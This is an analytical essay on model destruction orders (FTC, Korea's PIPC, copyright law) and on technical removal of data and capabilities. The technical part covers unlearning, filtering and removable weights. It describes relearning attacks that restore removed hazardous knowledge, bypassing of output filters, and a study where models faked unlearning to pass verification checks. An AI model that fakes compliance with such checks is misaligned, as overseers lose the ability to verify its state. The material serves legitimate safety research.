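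WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-management app to children as young as eight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that the companies collected children's data without properly informing parents and obtaining their consent, and kept it for too long. By February 2020, more than 279,500 people had used the app, and at least 18,600 of them, about 7%, had given an age under 13.

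Because of this minority, the order would have covered a model trained on all users' records. It applies to models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). But the complaint does not describe any trained model, so there may have been no model to destroy. The companies also agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and a federal court approved the settlement in March 2022, according to the FTC (2022). Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the order as the first use of the remedy under COPPA, the American children's privacy law.

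Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for people it suspected of crimes in its stores. Progressive Grocer, citing the FTC's complaint, reported that the company collected tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC objected that Rite Aid had used the images unfairly, whereas its earlier cases had concerned how companies collected or kept data. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It also required Rite Aid to destroy its images and models, identify the third parties other than government bodies that had received them, and instruct those parties to delete their copies.

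A remedy that depends on a model's origin can miss the model that caused the harm. If a supplier had trained a face recognition model on other people's photographs before Rite Aid began using it, the model would not derive from Rite Aid's images. The order to destroy models would not cover it, even if it had produced every false match.

### The reason for the remedy and its legal basis

In a 2021 article, FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and her co-authors argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they develop with it, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms*. A company that deleted only the data could still profit from the algorithm. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* described the deletion of Everalbum's models as just as significant as the new requirement to obtain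 users' consent.

In a statement published in the Federal Register (2021), Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted this with earlier settlements that let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology improved with unlawfully obtained data. He also regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty. The FTC could not seek one for a first offence of this kind because it had not turned its past decisions on deceptive data practices into a formal rule. Destroying the models was therefore the main loss it could impose on the company for its deception.

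The remedy's legal basis remains largely untested because Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself and the other companies settled. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC had long used to recover money from wrongdoers, did not authorise such awards. A developer could argue that destroying a model is another way of taking past gains without clear authority from Congress. The FTC could reply that it is only stopping the company from continuing to use the product of its deception, as an injunction normally does.

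American policy has also moved towards fewer restrictions on AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for reviewing FTC orders and changing or setting aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The decision suggests that the agency has become more reluctant to restrict AI products, but it does not withdraw disgorgement as a remedy, because the order had not required Rytr to destroy a model. A new disgorgement order against a general-purpose model would be a much larger step than any of the four earlier cases.

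### South Korea's order against Alipay

On 22 January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) ordered a model destroyed. The payment company Alipay had built it for Apple to estimate whether a customer would have enough money to cover App Store purchases. Edaily reported that the Korean payment service Kakao Pay had supplied information on about 40.45 million users, including phone numbers and email addresses, between 2019 and 2024.

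The PIPC (2025) found that Kakao Pay, Apple and Alipay had broken the rules on sending personal data abroad. It imposed penalties of 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) on Kakao Pay and 2.4 billion won on Apple. For Alipay, the PIPC's announcement lists only the order to destroy the model. A scoring model can work without retaining anyone's phone number, so the order makes more sense as disgorgement than as erasure. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* likewise compares the order with the FTC's practice and emphasises that deletion removes the asset a developer hopes to profit from.

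Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026. It had argued that it merely passed information to a partner to help Apple prevent payment fraud. Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat* reported that the court agreed with the PIPC that Alipay was working on Apple's behalf rather than Kakao Pay's, and that Kakao Pay was considering an appeal. The case concerned Kakao Pay's own conduct and penalties, so it offers little guidance on when the PIPC may order a model destroyed.

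### Destruction under American copyright law

Copyright owners in the United States can ask a court for destruction under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. 503(b). As part of a final judgment, the court may order the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of:

1. copies that the defendant made or used in violation of copyright
2. plates, moulds, masters, film negatives and other articles "by means of which such copies" may be reproduced

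The first part covers a model only if the model is itself an infringing copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out that American courts have yet to decide whether it is. The New York Times relied on section 503(b) when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, asking the court to order the destruction of all language models and training sets that incorporate its works.

The second part might cover a model that is not a copy. Suppose a court finds that a chatbot gave its users infringing copies of a novel, but that the weights are too unlike a book to count as a copy. The owner could argue that the outputs are infringing copies and that the model is an article by means of which they can be reproduced. On this argument, the owner would only have to prove what the model can produce, whatever form the novel takes inside it.

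The developer could reasonably reply that the statute's examples, a printing plate, a master recording and a film negative, all hold the work in some form. A court could conclude that "other articles" must do so too, and the parties would again have to dispute what the weights contain. The copyright owner would answer that the statute defines these articles by what people can do with them. No court has settled this for AI models.

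The words "such copies" impose another limit. If a developer infringed copyright only by copying books for training, and its model cannot reproduce any of them, the model is not a means of making more of those copies. The FTC's approach could still cover such a model because of how it was made. Section 503(b) also requires a violation, so it does not apply if the copying was fair use. Even where it applies, a judge can choose a less drastic measure, and might prefer one that stops the model from producing the novel.

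In the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. Leaving the models alone was consistent with the judge's earlier ruling that the training was lawful but downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Under the FTC's reasoning, however, unlawfully acquiring the books might have been enough to justify destroying a model built with them.

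### Whether destroying a whole model is excessive

Kogan's algorithm and Alipay's scoring model each had a narrow purpose, and the unlawfully obtained data was central to both. A general-purpose language model is different. In the example of the scraped court records, the 50,000 records made up about 0.0003% of the training data. If training cost $100 million and the cost is divided evenly among the tokens, the records account for:

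$100 million × 0.0000033 ≈ $330

The developer spent only $330 training its $100 million model on the records, but it may have gained far more than that from them, so destroying the model may be less absurd than it looks. If the chatbot can answer questions about court practice because of the records, law firms may pay a great deal for that ability. The best measure would compare the model's earnings with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the records, but developers rarely have such a model.

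The authority could instead estimate what the company saved by not paying for the data. At an invented price of $5 per record, that would be $250,000. Supporters of disgorgement object that any lesser remedy leaves the developer with its gain, but a sufficiently large fine can remove the gain too. It has to allow for developers that are never caught. If authorities catch one in ten, the fine would have to be about:

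$250,000 ÷ 0.1 = $2.5 million

The case for destruction is therefore stronger where an authority cannot impose an adequate fine, as with Everalbum, than in the EU, where the GDPR allows heavy fines. It is also stronger where the data had no lawful price. The people in the court records might have refused to sell their data at any price, and a fine based on a licence fee would charge the developer as if those people had agreed. Even then, an order that covers any model trained "in part" on unlawful data is too broad for general-purpose models. It would be more proportionate to require destruction only if the data contributed substantially to the model or if other penalties could not remove the developer's gain.

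Destroying a model also harms people who did nothing wrong. Paravision offered its technology to control access to buildings and facilitate payments, so its customers would have had to replace a working system. Businesses that had built products on a large language model would have to adapt them to another model and retest them. A longer deadline would reduce the disruption, but the developer would keep earning money from the model in the meantime. An authority with the necessary powers could make the developer give up those earnings.

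A developer might also keep much of what it gained by training a new model on the old one's answers before destroying the old one. This technique, called distillation, can transfer abilities without using the original data again. The Rite Aid order covers models "derived in whole or in part" from the images, which probably includes the new model. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" biometric information, and a company could argue that this excludes a model trained only on another model's answers.

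Copies that others already hold are harder to deal with. In December 2015 Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the Facebook data. Kogan and one of the affiliates certified that they had done so, but Phillips found that other people or organisations still had the data or models based on it. Rite Aid could at least contact the companies it had supplied, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually cannot contact those who have downloaded it.

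An order that leaves thousands of copies in circulation does little to protect Brandvold's data. It may still work as disgorgement, because the developer can no longer sell access to the model. However, other companies could go on offering the same weights, so the public would still have access to the model and its capabilities.

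## What retraining, unlearning and filtering remove

Destroying a general-purpose model over a small part of its training data is often excessive. An authority could instead order the developer to remove only the offending content or capability, such as scraped court records, a novel, or the ability to help someone make a weapon. The developer can try to comply by changing the training data, the weights, or only the system around the model. These methods differ greatly in cost, effectiveness, and what the developer can prove afterwards.

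### Removal and suppression

Researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call removal and suppression in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's weights. Suppression makes a model or system less likely to output certain content. A method that achieves one of these goals does not necessarily achieve the other.

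A chatbot that declines every question about Ilse Brandvold may still have weights that link her name to drink-driving. Less obviously, removing material from the training data may not stop a model from producing something similar. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its dataset contains no unlicensed copies of Disney's pictures, but it includes people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can still draw him. A model trained without Brandvold's name can also answer questions about her conviction if a user pastes a news report about it into the prompt.

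### Retraining without the data

The most direct way to remove data is to delete it from the dataset, discard the old weights and retrain from scratch. Researchers often call this the gold standard. Text absent from training cannot have affected the new weights, so the developer can prove removal with its dataset and training records.

Retraining also provides the formal definition of exact unlearning. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares probabilities rather than individual files. Let A be the training procedure, D the full dataset, S the data to remove and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set W of possible weights:

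P(U(A(D), D, S) is in W) = P(A(D without S) is in W)

Someone who sees only the resulting weights then cannot tell whether the developer unlearned S or never used it. Approximate unlearning lets the probability of an outcome differ slightly from its probability under retraining, for example by a factor of up to e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an outcome with a 10% chance under retraining has about a 9% to 11% chance under unlearning. Proofs that a method meets this looser standard rest on mathematical assumptions. According to Bogen and colleagues, nearly all such methods are for models that sort inputs into fixed categories or make similar predictions, and do not carry over directly to generative AI.

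Even exact unlearning may leave an ability untouched, because it only has to produce a model like one trained on the remaining data. Suppose the developer unlearns the court records exactly, by deleting them and retraining. The new model may still link Brandvold to her conviction if the remaining data includes a local newspaper's report of it. The chatbot can probably still answer questions about court practice too, because it learned from textbooks and published judgments.

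*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) separates unlearning for privacy from unlearning of capabilities. To protect privacy, the developer removes particular training data. To remove a capability, the developer uses sample texts that demonstrate it, which need not have been in the training data, and measures success by how much of the capability someone can bring back.

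Retraining the hypothetical $100 million model would cost roughly another $100 million. The developer could save money by collecting deletion requests and applying them all when it trains its next version, but the old version would stay in use until then. The developer also has to find every copy of the data and decide which data a request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should cover family photographs or pictures in which the person appears only in the background.

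### Training in separable parts

A developer can make later deletions cheaper by training the model in parts. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated", in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the dataset into shards, with each item in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
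3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves the weights before adding a new slice.
4. When a user asks something, the system combines the answers of all the models.

To delete a page, the developer restores the one model trained on it to the weights saved before training on the slice of data containing that page, then retrains from there without the page. The other models were never trained on the page, so the unlearning is exact.

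If 20 models cost $100 million in total, retraining one of them costs at most about $5 million. But the saving shrinks quickly when the data is scattered. For 50 pages spread at random over 20 shards, the expected number of models to retrain is:

20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

Keeping all the court records in one shard would avoid this, but the developer would have to foresee which sources might cause legal trouble.

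SISA also reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only part of the data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) says that developers need to combine SISA with other techniques, such as transfer learning, to limit the loss of accuracy on complex tasks. Transfer learning starts from a model that has already learned from other data, and SISA cannot efficiently remove anything from that starting model. Developers also cannot apply SISA to a model after training it in the ordinary way, so the method does not help with the large language models already in use.

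### Unlearning by further training

Most unlearning methods for language models train the model's existing weights a little more. The developer needs a "forget set" of unwanted text and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well. Lee and colleagues tested three common approaches. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the correct next token less likely. Maximising entropy pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on forget-set text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction. All three take very little computation compared with retraining.

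Researchers usually measure the unlearning of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that relate to weapons and attacks but are not themselves dangerous. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%.

By this measure, unlearning works. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on a model with 7 billion parameters, with each method tuned to lower the biology and cybersecurity scores to about 26%. The methods differ in how much they damage general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU test. One left the model with a score of 53.5%, while a method designed to resist relearning left it with 41.4%.

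However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can score 46% on the benchmark's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that researchers tend to check for side effects with MMLU, which has few questions close to the forbidden subject. A model could therefore lose much of its legitimate virology knowledge without a noticeable drop in its MMLU score.

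Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested whether a low score means the knowledge has gone. They used public models of up to 8 billion parameters and harmless substitutes such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl. After their strongest RMU edits for geography, the models ranked the correct answer first as the completion of a sentence only 47% to 60% of the time. When they instead offered possible answers one at a time and compared how strongly the model favoured "Yes", the correct answer came first for every fact tested.

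Edits to all 36 layers of a model to remove its ability to write Perl worked slowly at first, then cut the share of programming problems it solved from 46% to 11% within six training steps. This left almost no time to stop before damaging related skills. Edits to a single layer were easier to control and reached the target without excessive side effects in all five runs, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance. No method that Proud and Fram tested was at once selective, durable and harmless to related skills.

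### How often the knowledge comes back

Models treated with these methods usually recover the removed material when they are trained further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares methods on four models and finds that those that look best before further training tend to show the most recovery after it. In one model, RMU left accuracy on the unlearned material near chance, and further training raised it by 28 percentage points. A small recovery does not prove removal either, since some of the attempts had changed almost nothing and there was little to recover.

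The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on unrelated text can restore most hazardous abilities after unlearning with RMU. A business that trains an unlearned model on its own documents could therefore undo the unlearning without knowing it.

Some newer methods slow recovery. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions after standard unlearning. Further training raised the score to 51% in one test and 63% in a more demanding one. With the paper's added protection, the score in the more demanding test was 36%. That is a large improvement, but only against the kind of further training used in the experiment. In 2024, Bogen and colleagues doubted that unlearning would improve much soon, and the evidence from 2026 still largely supports that view for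 methods that edit a finished model.

### Copying a suppressed model into new weights

An experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain why the knowledge returns so easily. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When both models were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster than the other. Its weights had kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

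A third model, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, lacked this advantage and learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. The researchers concluded that a developer could first suppress an ability by ordinary unlearning, then distil the result into a new model, which would learn the wanted behaviour without inheriting the old weights.

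Their cheaper version, called UNDO, partly damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The number β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, the old weights are unchanged, and if α is 1, none of them remain. Larger values of α make the ability harder to bring back, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which may be the greater advantage, because sorting a whole dataset is difficult.

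These figures come from language and arithmetic tasks on small models, although UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. Applying it to the hypothetical $100 million model would still cost $60 million to $80 million. UNDO also doesn't meet the formal standard for removing someone's data. The new model learns from the outputs of a model that was trained on Brandvold's page, so the page may still influence the new model.

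### Filtering text before training

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by keeping the relevant text out of its training data. If the model already exists, the developer has to train a replacement. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, some with unfiltered data and others without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small language model then decided which flagged documents to exclude. The strictest version used only the list and removed about 8% of the documents. Running the small model used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

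The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous biology questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still little computation, and that gathering suitable text may be the greater obstacle. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

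Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of this resistance came from filtering. They rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which left its answers unchanged but altered how quickly it learned. After the same amount of further training, the rewritten model scored 69.3% on the questions it had practised, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without the rewriting. On new questions the rewritten model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%, but with only three runs of each this gap is uncertain. The experiment seriously weakens the claim that filtering itself makes relearning slow, but it doesn't show that the filtered model still contained the missing knowledge.

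They also give a simple proof that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it immediately. Suppose the input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is also x, and the model predicts a × x. If the developer releases it with a = 0, it always predicts 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss and its slope at that point are:

loss = ½(a − 1)²

slope at a = 0: −1

One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, which makes every prediction correct. Proving that a model's weights hold no hazardous information therefore does not prove that adding it would take long. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, but say that a guarantee must also limit how fast an attacker's training can work.

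In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. They excluded individual tokens rather than whole documents, so they could remove a medical sentence from a news story and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and was slightly worse at biology.

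Rathi and Radford found that recovering an ability lost to filtering took 13 times as many tokens as recovering it after RMU, an unlearning method. Filtering had more effect in larger models, though even the largest model they tested is small by current standards. Whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved is still an open question, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

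Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, but the models could still answer hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

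### Weights that the developer can delete

Filters make mistakes, so a developer that wants to catch nearly all hazardous text must also discard a good deal of harmless text. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the hazardous text but confine what it learns to weights that can later be deleted. *Gradient Routing* (2024) applied this idea to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved weights raised the model's loss by 0.182 on hazardous biology text and 0.032 on general web text, even after the model was retrained on some virology. The model therefore gave the correct token about 17% less probability on average in the hazardous text and 3% less in the general text, so the effect was selective, but the model kept some of the hazardous knowledge.

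Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For articles labelled as other subjects, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to regain the original level:

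| Method | Tokens needed to regain the original level |
|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

The method did as well as the stricter filter without discarding the related subjects, but it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes, because unlabelled text on the target subject tended to change the reserved weights anyway.

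In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. One training run produces a model with several removable modules, so a developer could give the full version to vetted laboratories and a reduced one to everyone else. The modules were better separated in larger models. This is the most promising result for an order about a known type of ability, because the developer could comply by deleting a module instead of retraining. But the developer must choose the modules before training begins, so the method would not help with an order about Brandvold, which no developer will have planned for.

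### Output filters

An output filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can install one quickly, and an authority can test it by sending prompts. For Brandvold, a filter may be the only practical remedy against a large chatbot. It could cover statements the model invents about her as well as those it learned.

There is precedent for accepting suppression. In 2019 the CJEU held that Google had to remove certain results of searches for a person's name from the EU versions of its search engine. Bogen and colleagues point out that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A chatbot operator could argue that hiding information about Brandvold is enough. The argument is weaker where a court treats storing the material as the infringement, as the Munich court did with the songs in Suno's weights.

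A filter also needs information about what it blocks. To protect Brandvold, the operator must keep her name, and perhaps enough detail to distinguish her from others who share it, which conflicts with her wish to have the data erased. A system that filters out "Spiderman" still holds information about Spiderman, even if the developer has removed it from the model. If the filter is too narrow, it misses descriptions that do not use the name, and if it is too broad, it blocks lawful parodies and unrelated superheroes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

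### What a developer can prove today

A developer's strongest evidence concerns the data it used. If it retrains from scratch, it can give an authority the new dataset, the training code and the records of the run. If it uses SISA, it can show which shards held the identified pages and that it replaced the affected models. This proves that those pages did not influence the new weights, provided the records are complete and genuine. It does not prove that the developer found every copy, or that the model cannot produce the same information from other sources. For filtered models, the evidence is often missing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with models often do not state how much data the developer filtered out.

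Approximate unlearning leaves no record showing that the data is absent, so an authority must examine the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides the available checks into those that look at a model's behaviour and those that look at its parameters. Checking behaviour alone is unreliable if the developer has a reason to cheat. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Zhou, Zhu and Liu made models produce the expected outputs without real unlearning, and these models passed existing checks about 97% of the time. Their own check compares the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. It was right in 98.9% of cases in one set of tests and 94.9% in another, and rejected more than 99% of the models with faked unlearning. An authority needs access to both versions of the model to use this check, so it should not let the developer delete the old weights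 beforehand.

The authority also has to test the file that people will use. Developers usually round a model's numbers after training and before release, which can erase small changes. In some of Proud and Fram's experiments, the effect of unlearning on the model's predictions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer that tests the model before rounding could therefore honestly report a result that doesn't apply to its product.

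Evidence about a capability is weaker still. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can show that its filters and access controls stopped the attacks it tried, and it can respond when someone finds a new one. The publisher of an open-weight model can show how much further training its testers needed to restore the ability, or that they failed to restore it within a stated budget. Neither result rules out a more effective attack or training method. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning applied to a finished model cannot by itself justify releasing the weights as safe. Filtering the training data and using removable weights provide better evidence, but given the results of Rosati and colleagues, a developer would also have to test equivalent forms of the same model before claiming that an ability is slow to return.

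## Whether a dangerous capability can be treated like stored data

Lawmakers who want dangerous capabilities removed from AI models might start from the rules on stored data, which authorities and courts already apply to models. Researchers have made a similar move with their methods. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning can help remove abilities that might aid people in making weapons, and notes that its original purpose was to protect privacy and copyright. The legal version would run as follows:

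1. The law treats what someone can obtain from a model by reasonable means as held in the model.
2. Someone can obtain a hazardous capability from some models by reasonable means.
3. Those models therefore hold the capability.
4. An authority that may order held material erased may therefore order the capability removed.

None of the authorities and courts cited above for their decisions on stored data has made this argument. It combines reasoning they developed for other purposes, and applying it to the four hypothetical models below is analysis rather than reported law.

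### What the premises take from existing law

The first premise has good support in Europe. The EDPB looks at what people can obtain from a model, however the model encodes it. The law firm Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* reads the Munich court's ruling on song lyrics as applying a similar test, which is whether someone can reproduce the text in practice, even if the model holds it only as probability values. That ruling was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, Guadamuz, who opposes treating weights as copies, objects to the court's use of the word "storage". If he is right, the argument fails at its first premise, at least for copyright.

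Even if he is wrong, the first premise leaves out a condition. Both European tests require the information to come from the training data. The EDPB's two-part anonymity test concerns people whose data the developer used for training. According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich court distinguished between a model that only takes information from its training data and one whose parameters contain that data in full. An accurate first premise would be that the law treats *training material* as held in a model if someone can extract it by reasonable means. A capability is not training material, so the third step no longer follows. Defenders of the argument need a separate reason for treating the two alike.

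The second premise depends on what it means to obtain a capability. Researchers usually say that a model has one if it performs well on tasks that seem to require it, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the field has no rigorous concept behind this. It sets out two possible definitions. Under one, a model f has a capability if it behaves approximately like a function g on a stated set of inputs A:

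f(x) ≈ g(x) for every x in A

Under one definition, a model can add if users can get correct sums from it, for example for all pairs of three-digit numbers. Under the other, a model can add if its weights contain a circuit that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active when someone asks for a sum.

A law meant to prevent harm could test whether a person with realistic resources could get substantial help with serious harm from a model, compared with what they could do without it. Under this test, it would not matter where the model's ability came from.

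### Four models and a restricted manual

Suppose a manual explains how to cause serious harm. A government has restricted it, but copies have appeared online. Its first page gives the name and home town of its author, who is alive and owns the copyright.

| Model | Anonymity test | Munich reasoning | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised the manual and recites it | Fails if the recited text identifies the author | Holds a copy | Capability present if the text gives the user substantial help |
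| Never saw the manual but can work out its content | No evidence against anonymity | Holds no copy | Capability present |
| Saw the manual but can neither reproduce nor use it | Passes as far as the author is concerned | Holds no copy | Capability absent, within the limits of the testing |
| Can recite and use the manual, behind a filter | Fails, because direct access counts | Holds a copy | Present in the model; the system may pass |

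The model that recites the manual may fail all three tests, but for different reasons. Under data protection law, the problem is the author's name and home town. If the developer removed every trace of the author, the model could pass with respect to that person and still explain the method. Under copyright law, the problem is the manual's wording. A developer could solve it by training the model to explain the method in its own words, but this might make the model more dangerous, since a clear explanation can be more useful than a difficult text. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe from another source and needs help only with its finer points. Reciting the text would help that user little.

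The model that never saw the manual is the hardest case for the argument. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a harmless example to explain how such a model is possible. A model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows all the features that define a tiger, because it needs them to identify cats and zebras. A user who describes a tiger in the prompt can get the model to reason about tigers again. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point about real hazards, warning that models may rebuild an unlearned ability by recombining harmless knowledge.

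The Munich reasoning doesn't cover this model, because there was no manual in its training data to reproduce. A court might still get the facts wrong if it inferred storage from the model's output. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word even though researchers had filtered those passages out of the training data. Its examples include the dates of American presidents' terms and a list of weekdays in December, which a model can continue from general knowledge. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment by removing every exact occurrence of 1,000 sequences that a small language model had memorised from the training data of a new one. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate. The Munich court ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.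 The same reasoning would work for a page of the manual that a model reproduced exactly, but not for a correct explanation in new words.

A calculation shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score defined by the researcher Feldman. It compares models trained with and without an example:

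score = P(correct answer, trained with the example) − P(correct answer, trained without it)

A similar subtraction, called cross-influence, measures the effect of one example on the model's answer to another. Suppose that models trained on the manual recite a certain page in 90% of attempts, and models trained without it never do. Suppose also that the first group correctly answers a practical question about the method in 90% of attempts, and the second group in 85%:

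reciting the page: 0.90 − 0 = 0.90

answering the question: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

Retraining without the manual would end the recitation but lower the success rate on the question by only five percentage points. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation recommend this kind of comparison to decide whether an inference comes from someone's data. It works well for Brandvold's complaint, which is about what the model learned from a page about her. For a hazardous capability it measures the wrong quantity, because the public is exposed to the remaining 85% success rate, whatever its source.

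The third model was trained on the manual but can neither reproduce nor use it. If that training was unlawful, the developer may still face a fine or an order to destroy the model, but the model contains nothing that would count under either European test. Whether the capability is really absent depends on what testers try. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, recommend training the model a little further on harmless text and comparing it with a model that was never trained on the material. If only the first model recovers the ability, it retained something from its original training. Further training on dangerous text proves less, because the new text may supply the missing knowledge. Where the knowledge came from doesn't matter to someone who wants to cause harm, so a capability test for an open-weight model would have to cover both kinds of further training, within realistic limits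 on cost.

For the filtered model, the data rules may be stricter than a rule about harm. The anonymity test considers direct access to the weights, and on the Munich reasoning the weights still contain the copy. But if a company keeps the weights secure and its filter blocks every realistic attempt, the public gets no dangerous help. A legislator could reasonably accept that result, or reject it because someone might steal the weights. Copying the stored-data approach would settle this choice without anyone having argued for it, because the rule would cover a model that might be safe in its present setting. It would also fail to cover a dangerous model that was never trained on the manual.

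### Who is protected

Data protection and copyright law give rights to particular people and organizations. Brandvold can ask a company to erase her data, and GEMA can sue over "Forever Young". Nobody owns the ability to explain a chemical reaction, so nobody can make a similar claim over it. A dangerous capability may also come from lawful and harmless training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from ordinary school chemistry, but that removing all school chemistry from a model would go too far.

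One reply is that public safety law doesn't require an owner or an unlawful ingredient. An authority can recall a car with faulty brakes even if the manufacturer bought every part legally and no one has been hurt. This is a good reason to allow regulation of dangerous models, but because it rests on risk, it doesn't need the claim that the model "holds" something. The reply therefore keeps the argument's conclusion but drops its third premise.

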